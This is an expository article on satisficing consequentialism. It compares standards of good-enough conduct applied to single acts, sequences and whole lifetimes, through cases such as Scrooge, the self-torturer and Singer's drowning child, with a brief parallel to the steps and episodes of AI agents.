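# Per-act and lifetime standards of good-enough conduct

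## What "good enough" means and what it can be applied to

In moral philosophy, a satisficing theory holds that an act can be right even when the agent had a better one available, provided that it does enough good. Every such theory needs a threshold at which conduct counts as good enough. It must also specify whether that threshold applies to each act, a series of acts taken together, or a whole life or career. A donor who gives a fortune one year and nothing the next may meet the threshold over the two years combined but fall short in the second year taken alone.

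Satisficing relaxes the classic, maximizing form of consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines an act as right if and only if its total good minus its total bad exceeds that of every incompatible act open to the agent on that occasion. Under this definition, if someone owns dirty but serviceable shoes, buying a new pair for $100 is wrong when a charity could save a life with the money. Watching television is also wrong on most evenings. Many people think this standard is too demanding, and satisficing is one way to make it less so.

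### Slote's proposal

The philosopher Michael Slote brought satisficing into ethics. The word came from economics, where Herbert Simon had used it for people and firms that settle for a satisfactory result. For example, someone who is moving may set a price for their house that seems good and sell at that price, without holding out for the most they could get. Simon's satisficers still pick the best option when they know of several above their target. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, defended the stronger claim that a rational person may turn down a better option that is plainly available.

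Slote's clearest case is a fairy-tale hero who is given a single wish and asks for enough money to keep himself and his family comfortable for the rest of their lives. The hero knows that more money would leave him better off, but he sticks to his request even if the wish-granter prods him. Slote observes that readers of such tales do not usually think the hero irrational. He concedes that some heroes hold back for other reasons, such as fear of offending the wish-granter or of what great wealth would do to them, and that these heroes are really seeking what is best for themselves. He claims only that a hero need not have any such reason.

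The hero's wish concerns his own good, but Slote also applies the idea to morality, using the example of a hotel manager. A poor family's car breaks down outside a resort hotel, and the manager offers them a free cabin. She gives them the first one that will do, without searching the list of empty cabins for the best. If a better cabin was empty, a maximizing theory seems to imply that she acted wrongly, whereas Slote thinks she did enough. A maximizer can answer that searching the list takes time and effort, so giving them the first decent cabin may have been the best choice. That answer is harder to give about the hero, since a bigger wish takes no more effort to make.

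Slote holds that a person may rationally seek less than the best both at a single moment and over a lifetime. The hero's case mixes the two, because one choice settles how well off the family will be for decades. The judgement is still about that single act, and the lifetime is only the period over which its benefits arrive.

### Absolute and comparative thresholds

"Good enough" has two meanings in this literature. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes outcomes that lie above some absolute level of goodness from outcomes that come reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about, and finds both ideas in Slote. Ben Bradley, a critic who objects that satisficing permits gratuitous harm, set out both versions in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) as conditions on the rightness of an act. Write u(a) for the good that an act a would produce. In simple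 form the two conditions are:

- Absolute: a is right if and only if u(a) ≥ n, or no available act would produce more good than a.
- Comparative: a is right if and only if u(a) ≥ c × u(best), where best is the best available act and c is a fraction between 0 and 1.

The clause after "or" in the absolute version covers situations where nothing the agent can do reaches n. It requires her to do the best she can, because without it every option in those situations would be wrong.

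When all the outcomes are bad, the comparative formula can set a bar that no act can reach. If the best available result is −10 and c is 0.6, for example, the bar is −6. Hurka's wording avoids this problem because it applies the fraction to the largest improvement the agent could make on the current situation. If the current value is −30 and the agent could raise it to −10, that improvement is 20. 60% of 20 is 12, so the bar is −18.

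The two versions can require quite different things. Suppose the absolute threshold is 100 and the comparative fraction is 60%. If things stand at 20 and the agent can raise them to 50 at most, the absolute version requires all 30 units of improvement, while the comparative version requires only 18. If things already stand at 110 and the agent can raise them to 150 at most, the absolute version requires nothing, while the comparative version requires 24.

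Later writers have also disagreed about which quantity the threshold should apply to. According to *When Enough Is Not Enough: Satisficing and Moral Efficiency*, Slote sets a threshold of utility and Richard Yetter Chappell sets one of burdensomeness to the agent. The paper itself favours a sufficiently high ratio between utility and burden. Scalar consequentialism does without a threshold; it ranks acts as better or worse than their alternatives and lays down no requirements. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell contrasts this view with maximizing and satisficing, and argues that the core insights of all three are compatible.

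### The principle and its domain

In both formulas, a stands for an act, but it can also stand for everything a person does in a month or a career, without changing the arithmetic. The formulas then set a standard for that longer stretch of conduct by comparing it with the other months or careers that were open to the person.

Jamieson and Elliot (2009) generalize this point in *Progressive Consequentialism*. They write that a consequentialist theory has at least three elements: an account of what makes consequences good or bad, a deontic principle, and a domain. The deontic principle, such as maximizing or satisficing, fixes how much of that value right conduct must secure. The domain is the set of things to which the principle applies. Hedonistic act utilitarianism requires each act to maximize pleasure. "Perfectionist Lifetime Minimalism", an example they make up to show how wide the range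 of theories is, differs in all three elements, since it requires each life to meet some minimal standard of perfection.

A theorist can also change only one element. A requirement to live the best life one could have lived keeps the maximizing principle but applies it to lives instead of acts. A requirement that every act reach a threshold still applies to acts but doesn't require maximizing. The principle can even differ by level, so that someone satisfices over single acts in order to maximize over a whole day. Jamieson and Elliot point out that settling for less in one case can serve a wider plan to do the most good, as when a busy person takes the first acceptable flight and uses the saved hour for something more important.

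Hurka accepts that satisficing is formally independent of any view about what is good, but he finds an absolute threshold plausible for pleasure or contentment and implausible for achievement. A Bach or an Einstein could reach any ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and it seems wrong to Hurka that the duty to develop one's talents should end there. If he is right, Perfectionist Lifetime Minimalism is coherent but unappealing. The problem comes from combining a perfectionist view of value with a satisficing principle, so it is no reason to reject applying such principles to whole lifetimes.

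Writers on satisficing sometimes shift between judging single acts and judging conduct over a longer period. Jamieson and Elliot, who go on to reject satisficing, say that it draws support from cases like that of someone who spends six nights a week building houses for a charity and the seventh watching television, and who does not seem open to criticism for it. The judgement is hard to dispute, but it supports a threshold for the week. The seventh night alone produces almost no good for anyone else, so a threshold for single acts would have to be very low to permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of satisficing makes a similar shift. It describes the view as a duty to do what creates enough utility, but then uses other acts to excuse an omission, explaining that failing to give to one charity is not wrong if one gives enough to others.

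An act is anything an agent does or omits to do on one occasion, such as watching television instead of building a house. A sequence is a run of acts by the same agent, judged as a whole. A lifetime is the longest sequence, everything the agent does over a life or, for professional conduct, over a career. A per-act standard is one that every act must meet, while a sequence or lifetime standard is one that the acts must meet taken together. Philosophers also call norms for single acts "local" and norms for sequences "global". "Global consequentialism" is the view that acts, motives, character traits and everything else should each be judged by their own consequences, so it uses "global" in a different sense. Jamieson and Elliot remark that someone who holds this view still has to decide on a particular occasion which of these things to judge.

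Researchers who build AI agents divide conduct in a similar way. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model that works in a loop. A step is one turn of that loop, in which the model produces a thought and an action and its environment returns an observation. An episode is one task or run from start to finish, and in that paper it ends when the agent has an answer or reaches the maximum number of steps. A deployment is all the episodes an AI system runs while it is in use.

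*From Memory to Skills* (2026) gives a formal model of such a series. The system receives a feedback score R after each episode, and its objective is to maximize the total, R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. (An episode is a unit of feedback, so a single task can span several episodes if the user asks for corrections.) The principle is maximizing, and the domain is the whole series. Requiring only that the total reach a set figure would replace maximizing with a good-enough standard but keep the same domain. Requiring every score to reach a set figure would also change the domain, from the whole series to each episode.

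### Ten occasions

A constructed example shows what depends on the domain. An agent knows that there will be ten occasions to do good. Each allows anything from 0 to 10 units, and no act does any harm. The standard is either 6 units on every occasion or 60 units in total. The figure of 6 is arbitrary, but both standards require the same amount overall, so any disagreement between them comes from the domain alone.

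| Record | Total good | 6 on every occasion | 60 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 every time | 60 | passes | passes |
| 10 six times, 0 four times | 60 | fails | passes |
| 9 nine times, 0 once | 81 | fails | passes |

Any record that passes the per-act standard also passes the total standard, since ten acts of at least 6 units add up to at least 60. The reverse does not hold. In the last row, a record of 81 fails the per-act standard because the agent did nothing on one occasion, while a record with 21 fewer units of good passes. Someone who cares only about how much good gets done will find that perverse, but the person who needed help on that occasion might not. On a scalar view, records don't pass or fail, and 81 is simply better than 60.

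Slack is the room a standard leaves for doing less than the best. Both standards leave 40 units of it, because the agent could do 100 and has to do only 60. Under the per-act standard, the agent gets 4 units of slack on each of ten occasions and cannot move any of it between occasions. Under the total, the agent can use the slack anywhere, and could use all of it by doing nothing on four occasions. The total therefore gives the agent far more freedom. Counting only whole units, about 4.5 billion records pass the total, compared with 9,765,625 that pass the per-act standard.

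Offsetting means making up for a shortfall or a harm in one act by doing more good in another. In the record of 81, the nine good acts exceed 6 by 3 units each, a surplus of 27, and the empty occasion falls short by 6. Under the total standard, the surplus makes up for the shortfall with 21 units left over, but the per-act standard doesn't allow this. The idea of drawing on surplus merit is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) describes a medieval Catholic doctrine that the saints did more than their own salvation required, and that the Church could use the excess to remit other people's sins. Luther and Calvin rejected this doctrine. Luther held that no one, not even a saint, does all that duty requires, so there is no surplus to distribute.

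The word supererogatory, for acts that are good to do but not required, also comes from that doctrine. The standard modern example, from J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes", is the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. Which acts count as supererogatory depends on the domain as well. Under the per-act standard, each of the nine acts worth 9 units goes 3 units beyond duty, even though the record as a whole fails. Under the total standard, if those nine acts come first, the agent passes 60 on the seventh, and any good done after that is beyond duty.

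An imperfect duty is one that an agent must fulfil over time but with some choice of when, how or how much. The distinction between perfect and imperfect duties comes from the natural law tradition, and Kant's version is the best known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form of an imperfect duty as "sometimes and to some extent", and that of a perfect duty as "never" or "always". An imperfect duty is still binding, so someone who never helps anybody has failed in one. Declining to jump on a grenade, however, violates no duty. The standard of 60 in total works like an imperfect duty with a specified total, because the agent has to help but may choose the occasions.

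How much of that choice the agent has depends on what she has already done. After nine acts of 6 units, the total standard requires 6 on the tenth occasion. After nine acts of 9, it requires nothing. After five acts of 10 and four of 0, it requires 10, which is the most she can do. The per-act standard requires 6 in all three cases.

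## Judging acts one by one, and when acceptable acts make an unacceptable whole

In the example of the ten occasions, every record that met the standard of 6 units each time also reached 60 in total. More generally, if an agent faces n occasions, and each act does at least m units of good whatever she does on the others, the total is at least n × m. Someone who cares only about reaching that total can check the acts one at a time.

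This guarantee holds only if the good of the separate acts adds up, and it covers no more than n × m. A standard that lets the agent do nothing on any given occasion sets m at zero, so an agent can meet it ten thousand times without doing any good.

The moral philosopher Douglas Portmore describes a case in which two acts would each do good alone but cause harm together. A doctor has two medicines, either of which cures the patient if given alone, but which kill him if given together. If the cure is worth 10 and the death −100, a judge who looks at each dose in isolation scores it at 10 and finds it acceptable. The judge would therefore approve both doses even when the doctor gives both and the patient dies.

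Describing the second dose more fully removes the difficulty. Once the doctor has given the first medicine, giving the second is lethal, and anyone who judges it by its actual effects will condemn it. Such interactions are a problem only for a per-act standard that ignores what the agent has already done. Bales and Benn (2020), in *Supererogation and sequence*, therefore treat two acts as different whenever their consequences differ. They then describe three cases in which every act still looks acceptable but the whole does not.

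### Scrooge, the Saint and the hundredth colleague

On one reading of Dickens's story, Scrooge is a man of principle. He never lies, cheats or defrauds anyone, and he does his duty scrupulously, but he refuses on every occasion to do more. The Saint always chooses what is better for others, however bad it is for her, and gives up any project of her own that conflicts with someone else's needs. Sara gives birthday presents to 99 of her 100 colleagues and decides not to give one to the hundredth.

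Supererogatory acts are optional, so Scrooge may decline each one and the Saint may perform each one. Sara, likewise, owes nobody a present. Yet something seems wrong with all three patterns. Bales and Benn call them "problematic" and deliberately leave open whether that means bad or forbidden. They think that Sara is probably thoughtless, but that there is also something wrong with what she does, so the fault is not only in her character.

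The puzzle comes from a principle called Harmony, which says that a sequence of acts is morally problematic only if at least one act in it is. Harmony cannot be true if Scrooge's life is problematic and none of his refusals is, even though the principle sounds obvious.

Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* imagines that you could bring a stranger one dollar by giving up a zillionth of a dollar, where a zillion is some enormous number. Wu assumes that you may keep your money, since nobody has to give up anything to bring a stranger one dollar. But if you face this choice a zillion times and decline each time, you keep one dollar in total and a zillion strangers each go without one. If someone had offered you that exchange as a single choice, you would have had to give the dollar. The conflict arises even though the acts don't interact and their gains simply add up, because each choice requires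 you to give nothing, and so the requirements also add up to nothing.

### Denying the supererogatory, or denying that anything is wrong

Bales and Benn look for solutions in the theory of rational choice, which has similar puzzles. One involves circular preferences. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to carrots and carrots to apples will pay 5 cents to swap an apple for a carrot, 5 more to swap the carrot for a banana, and 5 more to swap the banana for an apple. She ends up with the apple she started with and 15 cents less. The usual answer is that no rational person has such preferences. The moral counterpart is that no act is supererogatory, because morality always requires the best act. On this view, Scrooge repeatedly does wrong, and Harmony still holds.

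Bales and Benn set this solution aside as a last resort, quoting Richard Brandt's remark that an ethics without supererogation is "a morality only for saints". It is the maximizing view that satisficing was meant to relax, so it doesn't help someone who wants a good-enough standard. It also doesn't explain the Saint, because if morality always requires the best act, and the best act is usually the one that helps others most, she has done nearly everything right.

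The other way to keep Harmony without faulting any single act is to deny that the sequences are problematic. Brian Hedden does this for a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, faster and faster, so that all the offers fit into a finite time. She wants as much apple as possible, but she will be banished from Eden if she eats infinitely many slices. One slice never changes whether the number she eats is infinite, so it always makes sense to take the next one, and she ends up banished. Hedden thinks Eve is unfortunate but not irrational. In his view, a person should treat her past and future selves as she treats other people, and separate people who each act rationally can get a bad result as a group.

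By analogy, Scrooge's life would be unfortunate but not morally faulty. Bales and Benn find that hard to believe. They point out that the analogy is weaker in ethics than in the theory of rationality, because people often have moral duties to coordinate with one another. If Scrooge's earlier and later selves are like different people, they may still have a duty to make sure one of them gives.

### Letting the sequence change the verdict on its acts

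Another approach keeps Harmony by letting the sequence affect the verdict on the acts in it. In what Bales and Benn call the "smooth" version, every act in a problematic sequence is itself problematic to some extent. Strangely, the Saint would then never have performed a supererogatory act, since such acts are good by definition and all of hers would be at least slightly bad.

In the "lumpy" version, only some of the acts are problematic. This fits Sara well, because her decision to leave out the hundredth colleague after giving presents to the other 99 stands out. It may violate a duty of impartiality, or it may simply be cruel. The lumpy version fits Scrooge less well, because his refusals look alike and it seems arbitrary to condemn some of them and excuse the rest.

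An imperfect duty can remove the arbitrariness. Suppose that Scrooge must help at some point in his life and knows that he will have exactly ten chances. He may pass up any of the first nine, but if he passes up all nine, he must help on the tenth. Refusing then would be wrong because it would break the duty, even though it looks just like the earlier refusals. The Saint may similarly have an imperfect duty to look after herself, so that after enough self-denial she must do something for her own sake.

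The standard of 60 units over ten occasions works the same way, but it can remove an agent's leeway much earlier. An agent who does nothing on the first four occasions must do as much as possible on each of the remaining six.

Real people do not know how many chances they will have. Bales and Benn suggest that each time an agent puts off an imperfect duty, she should think it a little more likely that she will die before fulfilling it, and that once this risk passes some threshold, she must act at the next opportunity. This needs an extra assumption, because if the chance of dying before the next occasion is always 2%, waiting once more is no riskier the fiftieth time than the first, and a threshold of 5% would let her wait for ever. The argument works if the chance grows, as it does with age, or if her own record convinces her that she will go on refusing.

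### Norms for whole sequences

The remaining option is to give up Harmony. Bales and Benn prefer this option, which they call the sequential approach. On this view, a sequence can violate a global norm even when every act in it satisfies the local ones, so Scrooge's life is open to criticism even though none of his refusals is. An agent in these cases can still satisfy both sets of norms, because supererogatory acts are optional and the agent can always build an acceptable sequence from acceptable acts.

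This approach changes what supererogation means. If an act counts as supererogatory on local grounds alone, all the Saint's acts still qualify, but a good person will sometimes have reason to avoid such acts because of the pattern they would form. If an act must also fit suitably into that pattern, nobody can tell whether it is supererogatory without looking at the agent's past and likely future. Bales and Benn accept that each version has a drawback but think both are tolerable.

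A reviewer raised a more serious objection, which returns to Scrooge and his ten known chances to give. It seems plausible that Scrooge ought to give on the tenth if he has not given on the first nine, and that a conditional obligation becomes unconditional once its condition is met. Together these claims imply that a Scrooge who has refused nine times ought to give on the tenth. His tenth refusal would then be wrong in itself, which the sequential approach denies.

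Bales and Benn reject the first claim. On the sequential view, an imperfect duty can rule out the sequence of ten refusals without requiring an act on any particular occasion, even the last. This is consistent, but it makes the duty much less useful as a guide. On the tenth day, Scrooge can avoid violating the global norm only by giving, yet on this view he is not required to give. Bales and Benn acknowledge that readers who find the conditional obligation obvious will lean towards the act-based approach. They say that the three puzzles cannot settle the matter and that their own preference rests on wider moral views.

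They also offer a case in which it is hard to blame any one act. Kwame may give each of his twin daughters anything from nothing to £10 a week in pocket money. He gives one £1 and the other £10. He could correct this by giving the first daughter more or the second less, so neither payment is obviously the mistake. A defender of per-act standards can reply that Kwame settles both amounts in one decision, which is itself an act. This reply would fail if he had set the amounts independently, months apart, though the second decision would then be an obvious candidate for blame.

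### Whether sequences need judging at all

Richard Yetter Chappell defended this kind of answer in general terms in *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009). Portmore had argued that a moral theory must assess sequences as well as acts, and used the two medicines as evidence. Chappell replied that the theory only needs to describe each act fully. Giving the second medicine is wrong if the patient has taken the first, and fine otherwise.

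Portmore replied in the comments that he accepted those verdicts but that they did not affect his argument. He argued that people also judge the sequence of giving both medicines to be wrong, and a moral theory should account for this. That judgement cannot be derived from verdicts on single acts, because a sequence can be impermissible even when each act in it is permissible, as when a doctor may give either medicine but not both. Portmore also said that people can fulfil or surpass an imperfect duty only by performing certain sequences of acts.

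Chappell took up both points in *Ethics without Act-Sequences* (2009). He argued that permissible acts can form an impermissible sequence only when the acts are described in too little detail. Drinking is usually permissible and so is driving home, but driving home drunk is not. Someone who condemns drinking and driving is condemning the drunk driving, and Chappell could not see what it would add to call the whole sequence wrong too. He treated imperfect duties the same way. Suppose someone has a duty to give to charity either at the office or at home. Failing to give at home is wrong only if she gave nothing at the office.

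Chappell is right that one can often restate a complaint about a sequence as a complaint about an act in context. In the charity case, however, the omission at home is wrong because of a duty to give in one place or the other, which covers both occasions. Even a judge who passes verdicts only on single acts may need a requirement on the whole sequence to reach those verdicts. The lifetime total of 60 is such a requirement.

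Chappell does allow judgements about some extended conduct. In *Actualism and Complex Actions* (2009), he accepts that driving to the store is one action, although it takes many movements, because a person can decide on it now and the decision will be effective. A mere sequence includes later choices that the agent cannot settle in advance. In the comments on the post, Portmore found Chappell's argument that agents ought not to form intentions that will be ineffective compelling, but he did not concede that judging sequences is a mistake.

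In later work, Portmore asks how the status of an act relates to that of the larger options it belongs to. In *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, for example, Portmore (2016) asks whether baking a pie is permissible because baking a pumpkin pie is, or the other way round. If the status of the more complete option explains the status of the less complete one, a person's acts get their status from a wider course of conduct, but only from one that is among her options.

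### Long projects with vague ends

Chappell's treatment of the charity case relies on there being a last chance to give. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, describe a similar case and then one without a last chance. In the first, someone wants to buy milk on the way home, where seven shops sell it. She may pass any of them, but if she passes the first six, she must stop at the seventh. Someone writing a book, by contrast, has to spend many hours typing, but the book doesn't depend on any particular minute. She can always read one more newspaper article first, but if she always does, she will never write the book.

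Sergio Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* develops the point with another example. Mary wants to run a marathon, and she also likes to sing. Her goal is vague, since she has not decided which marathon to run or how fast, and no exact number of training minutes would make her ready. Missing one session is unlikely to matter, and delaying a session by a second matters even less, so at any given moment she can reasonably go on singing. But if she does so at every moment, she will not be ready to run, and she would rather run a marathon than have any amount of extra singing.

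Tenenbaum concludes that Mary can act irrationally over a period without acting irrationally at any moment in it. He calls this "top-down irrationality" and assesses her conduct from two perspectives. From the punctate perspective, which covers her choice at a single moment, she may do what she most prefers just then or train instead for the sake of her project. From the extended perspective, which covers the whole period, he considers whether she used the permission to train often enough to achieve her end.

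Mary can also fail in the opposite way, by training at every opportunity and never singing. She would then have neglected her other end, even though she was free to train on each occasion. Mary's two failures resemble those of Scrooge and the Saint. But Tenenbaum is writing about rationality and explicitly sets aside satisficing as a theory of morality. His account applies to ethics only if a moral aim such as "help others enough over your life" is vague in the way Mary's aim is.

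This is a reason to think carefully before attaching a figure to a lifetime standard. A figure lets an observer say when the agent's slack ran out and which later acts fell short, whereas without one it may be clear that she did too little but impossible to say when she went wrong.

### Why Tenenbaum thinks satisficing is unavoidable

Mary cannot both sing as much as possible and train as much as possible. According to Tenenbaum, instrumental rationality, which concerns only taking the means to one's ends, requires her to revise these ends until they no longer conflict. It does not determine how much weight each should get. The simplest revision is to aim for enough of each, given that she also pursues the other.

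Both of the new ends are vague, so there is no greatest amount of singing compatible with enough training, or at least none that Mary could identify. Singing for another millisecond would always seem harmless. She therefore cannot succeed by reaching a maximum. She succeeds if she does enough of each, and in Tenenbaum's view she needs to do nothing more to be rational. This would be true even if she had unlimited time and a perfect ability to calculate, so satisficing is not merely a shortcut for people with limited minds.

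A maximizer can reply that Mary is satisficing only locally, like a house seller who takes a satisfactory price. A seller who accepts $150,000 gets less money than she expects she would by waiting, but she also wants the anxiety and the viewings to end, so accepting may be her best choice given all her aims. She is then a local satisficer about price but a global maximizer across her aims. If a buyer offered her $150,000 and $160,000 at the same time, she would have no such reason to take the lower sum, and Tenenbaum agrees that taking it would be irrational.

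Tenenbaum replies that this description fits only someone who has an overall ranking to maximize. Mary may have no settled view of how much singing she would give up for an extra week of training. A decision theorist could extract a ranking by asking her about thousands of hypothetical trade-offs, but her answers might not reflect anything important about her. Tenenbaum grants that an agent with a complete ranking should maximize, so the disagreement is about whether people with several long-term ends have or need such a ranking.

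### The self-torturer

Much of this debate goes back to a thought experiment in Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A person wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Adjacent settings feel the same to him, so each week he seems to have good reason to take the money. At setting 1,000 he will have $10 million and be in such agony that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

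The case threatens the simple arithmetic of adding up. Suppose that one number, u(k), measures how well off he is at setting k, money and pain included. The change from setting 0 to setting 1,000 is the sum of the changes at the thousand steps:

u(1,000) − u(0) = [u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(1,000) − u(999)]

If every step made him better off, the gains would add up and he would prefer the last setting to the first, but he does not. So either some steps make him worse off without seeming to, or no single number measures how well off he is.

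Tenenbaum and Raffman reject the single number. They hold that any solution should respect what they call Non-Segmentation, the principle that the self-torturer must stop before the end of the series but could take any one step offered in isolation. In their example of an isolated step, researchers offer Barry, who has chronic back pain, $100,000 for one injection that will worsen the pain by an amount he cannot feel. It seems reasonable for him to accept, even if his pain is already at a level where a self-torturer ought to have stopped.

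They explain the difference by saying that the self-torturer has two vague projects: living relatively free of pain and making enough money. His project of avoiding pain gives him reason to stop at any point in the series, but if he stops too soon, he won't make enough money. He acts rationally if he ends up with enough money and acceptably little pain. Barry faces a single injection, so no run of choices threatens his project of avoiding pain, and he has no comparable reason to refuse.

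Michael Bratman's solution is to make a plan and keep to it. The self-torturer might decide in advance to stop at setting 25, and keep to that because he expects abandoning the plan would lead him all the way to the top setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person could go on to 26, stop there and be content. A plan may help someone with weak resolve, but they see no reason why rationality should require one. White (2017) finds both the plan-based solutions and Tenenbaum and Raffman's account incomplete in important ways.

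### Replies on behalf of maximizing

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defend the single number by questioning whether adjacent settings really are the same. If the self-torturer tried the settings many times in random order and described each one, he might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. He should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the extra money. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, and that the solution does not extend to repeated small risks, such as the risk from each cigarette.

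In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson replies that these puzzles are versions of the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does. Philosophers who disagree about vagueness still tend to agree that the claim about single grains must be false somewhere, even if nobody can say where. Elson thinks the same is true of the claim that it is always better to put off work a little longer or to turn the dial once more.

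Elson first works through a case with exact figures. A shepherd has ten hours until nightfall to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. He needs 15 stones, each takes half an hour to move, and he cannot stop once he has begun. The finished cairn is worth 200 units to him, and for each stone he moves he misses a television programme worth 4. If he picks the best option at every half-hour, he watches television for two and a half hours and then builds, for a net gain of 140, so maximizing at each moment does not make him put the job off for ever. If nobody can say exactly how many stones make a cairn, it becomes unclear when he should start, but Elson sees no reason to conclude that maximizing would then lead him to disaster.

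Elson then assigns exact figures to the self-torturer's case too. The money is worth 5 units per setting, and the badness of the pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. Moving from setting 9 to 10 adds about 4.4 units of pain, which is less than the money is worth, but moving from 10 to 11 adds about 5.9, so he should stop at 10. By setting 16 he is worse off than when he started. A real person would not know the figures and could not locate the best stopping point, but there could still be one.

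Chappell argues against the idea of a vague project in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016). An author usually wants her book to be better and to be finished sooner, and she trades these aims off against each other rather than aiming for some vague level of adequacy. Her aims are matters of degree, and calling the book "good enough" is a loose way of describing the trade-off. The one plausible exception he mentions is a child who longs to be inside a cloud, since it may be unclear whether the child's aeroplane was ever fully inside one.

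These replies weaken the claim that nobody could pursue a long-term end by maximizing, but they do not show that everyone has a precise enough ranking to do it. Non-Segmentation also remains a difficulty for them. In Elson's model, moving from 10 to 11 is a mistake even if someone offers that step only once, yet many people would accept $10,000 for a difference they could not feel. Chappell's description is attractive for helping others, since each further person helped is a further good. But a duty to help *enough* requires a line somewhere on that graded scale, and the line may be vague even if the good itself is precise.

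### When the choices are moral

Some moral theories produce the self-torturer's pattern without any vagueness. Partial aggregation is the view that many smaller harms can outweigh a greater one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. On the version Wu uses, one should save 20 arms rather than one life, and 20 fingers rather than one arm, but one life rather than any number of fingers. An agent who holds this view faces three choices between groups of islanders, all different people.

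| Day | The agent saves | The agent could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |
| Total | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers |

Each choice is right according to the theory, but together they save exactly half of what the opposite choices would have saved. Joe Horton uses cases like this to argue against partial aggregation. Wu defends the view by distinguishing two ways to choose over time. On the Immediate Perspective, the agent considers only her current choice and its effects, including those on her later options. On the Planning Perspective, she compares the outcomes of all the sequences of choices open to her and follows one that leads to a best outcome.

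Both perspectives have awkward consequences. Under the Immediate Perspective, she ought to save the smaller total over three days, although she would have to save the larger one if she could choose between the totals at once. Under the Planning Perspective, Monday's choice depends on whether she will live to face the other two, so a weak heart could change whom she ought to save. Wu observes that each objection relies on the rival perspective, and concludes that a theory must adopt one or the other.

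For many theories, that choice never arises in practice. Wu says that, once formalized, the two perspectives permit the same paths whenever there are finitely many choices and comparisons between options are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Comparisons are transitive in a maximizing theory with a single scale of value. They may not be under a good-enough standard, because its slack can permit each of many small refusals and still forbid the outcome of making them all.

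### Checking whether a per-act standard will do

Three checks will catch most of these failures before someone relies on a standard for single acts.

1. Find out whether the effect of one act depends on the others. If it does, describe each act together with what the agent has already done, as the doctor must with the second medicine, and judge it again.
2. Decide whether the end is precise or vague. With a precise end, work out how many chances remain and how much the agent still has to do, and hold her to every remaining act once the slack has gone. With a vague end, judge the whole period and do not insist on naming the act that went wrong.
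3. Imagine the agent making the same permitted choice every time: never helping, always helping, or always leaving out the same person. If the result would be unacceptable, add a requirement on the sequence.

The per-act standard is enough if none of the checks reveals a problem and the per-act threshold multiplied by the number of occasions is at least the total wanted.

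## Setting a limit on what a lifetime of helping can require

In Wu's example, a huge number of permissible refusals add up to something unacceptable. Helping raises the opposite problem, because each small sacrifice seems to be a duty, yet someone who made all of them would have almost no life of her own. A lifetime standard can limit these duties, but whoever sets the limit has to decide what to measure and what a person still owes after reaching it.

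### Singer's pond and the problem of repetition

In the 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", the philosopher Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in will muddy your clothes, and nearly everyone agrees that you must do it anyway. Singer thinks that the same reasoning applies to famine relief. Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), sets out the argument in four steps:

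1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
2. If you can prevent something bad without giving up anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to.
3. You can do this by donating to aid agencies.
4. So it is wrong not to donate.

The pond example is supposed to show that readers already accept the second step. That step ignores what you have given before, so you must keep giving until a further gift would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a life, such as an adequate education for your own children. Singer accepts this consequence. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he supposes that a $200 donation saves a child's life, and tells the donor not to celebrate with champagne or even a film, because the money could go towards saving another child.

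The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* lists several differences between saving a child from a pond and giving to charity. The child is nearby, you can see whom you would be helping, and nobody else can help. Singer and others deny that these differences matter. But readers also tend to imagine the pond as a single event, whereas a donor who saves one person from famine immediately faces another in the same position. If you kept coming across drowning children and had to drop what you were doing each time, many people would say that you could eventually stop.

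Timmerman tests this with a hypothetical case. Unlucky Lisa's bank tells her that hackers are taking $200 from her account every five minutes and will continue until she comes in person to put a hold on it. The bank will not reimburse her, and if the account goes into debt it will seize her possessions. She can walk there in under five minutes. On the way, she finds hundreds of newly formed ponds, each containing a small child who will drown unless she pulls the child out. Each rescue takes about fiveminutes, so it costs her about $200. Once she enters the bank, all the children still in the water will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

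Eight hours of rescues would save 96 children and cost Lisa $19,200. Singer's principle requires her to continue until almost everything she owns is gone. She might stop in time to keep a studio flat and a healthy diet, but not her house, car, books or art. Since the ponds fill again every day, she could never rebuild her life. Timmerman thinks that morality allows her, at least once in her remaining 80 years or so, to reach the bank early enough to afford an evening at the theatre. A theatre trip is far less important than a child's life, so if she may do this once, the second step of Singer's argument is false. People can consistently accept this and still hold that they must save the child in Singer's pond, because they were imagining a single rescue.

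One of the two objections Timmerman considers is that Lisa really must give up everything. He expects impartial consequentialists to say this and does not try to change their minds. But Singer wanted to show that people who are not consequentialists are already committed to giving away a large part of their spare income. If those people think Lisa may have her evening out, Singer's pond example does not commit them to a principle that forbids it.

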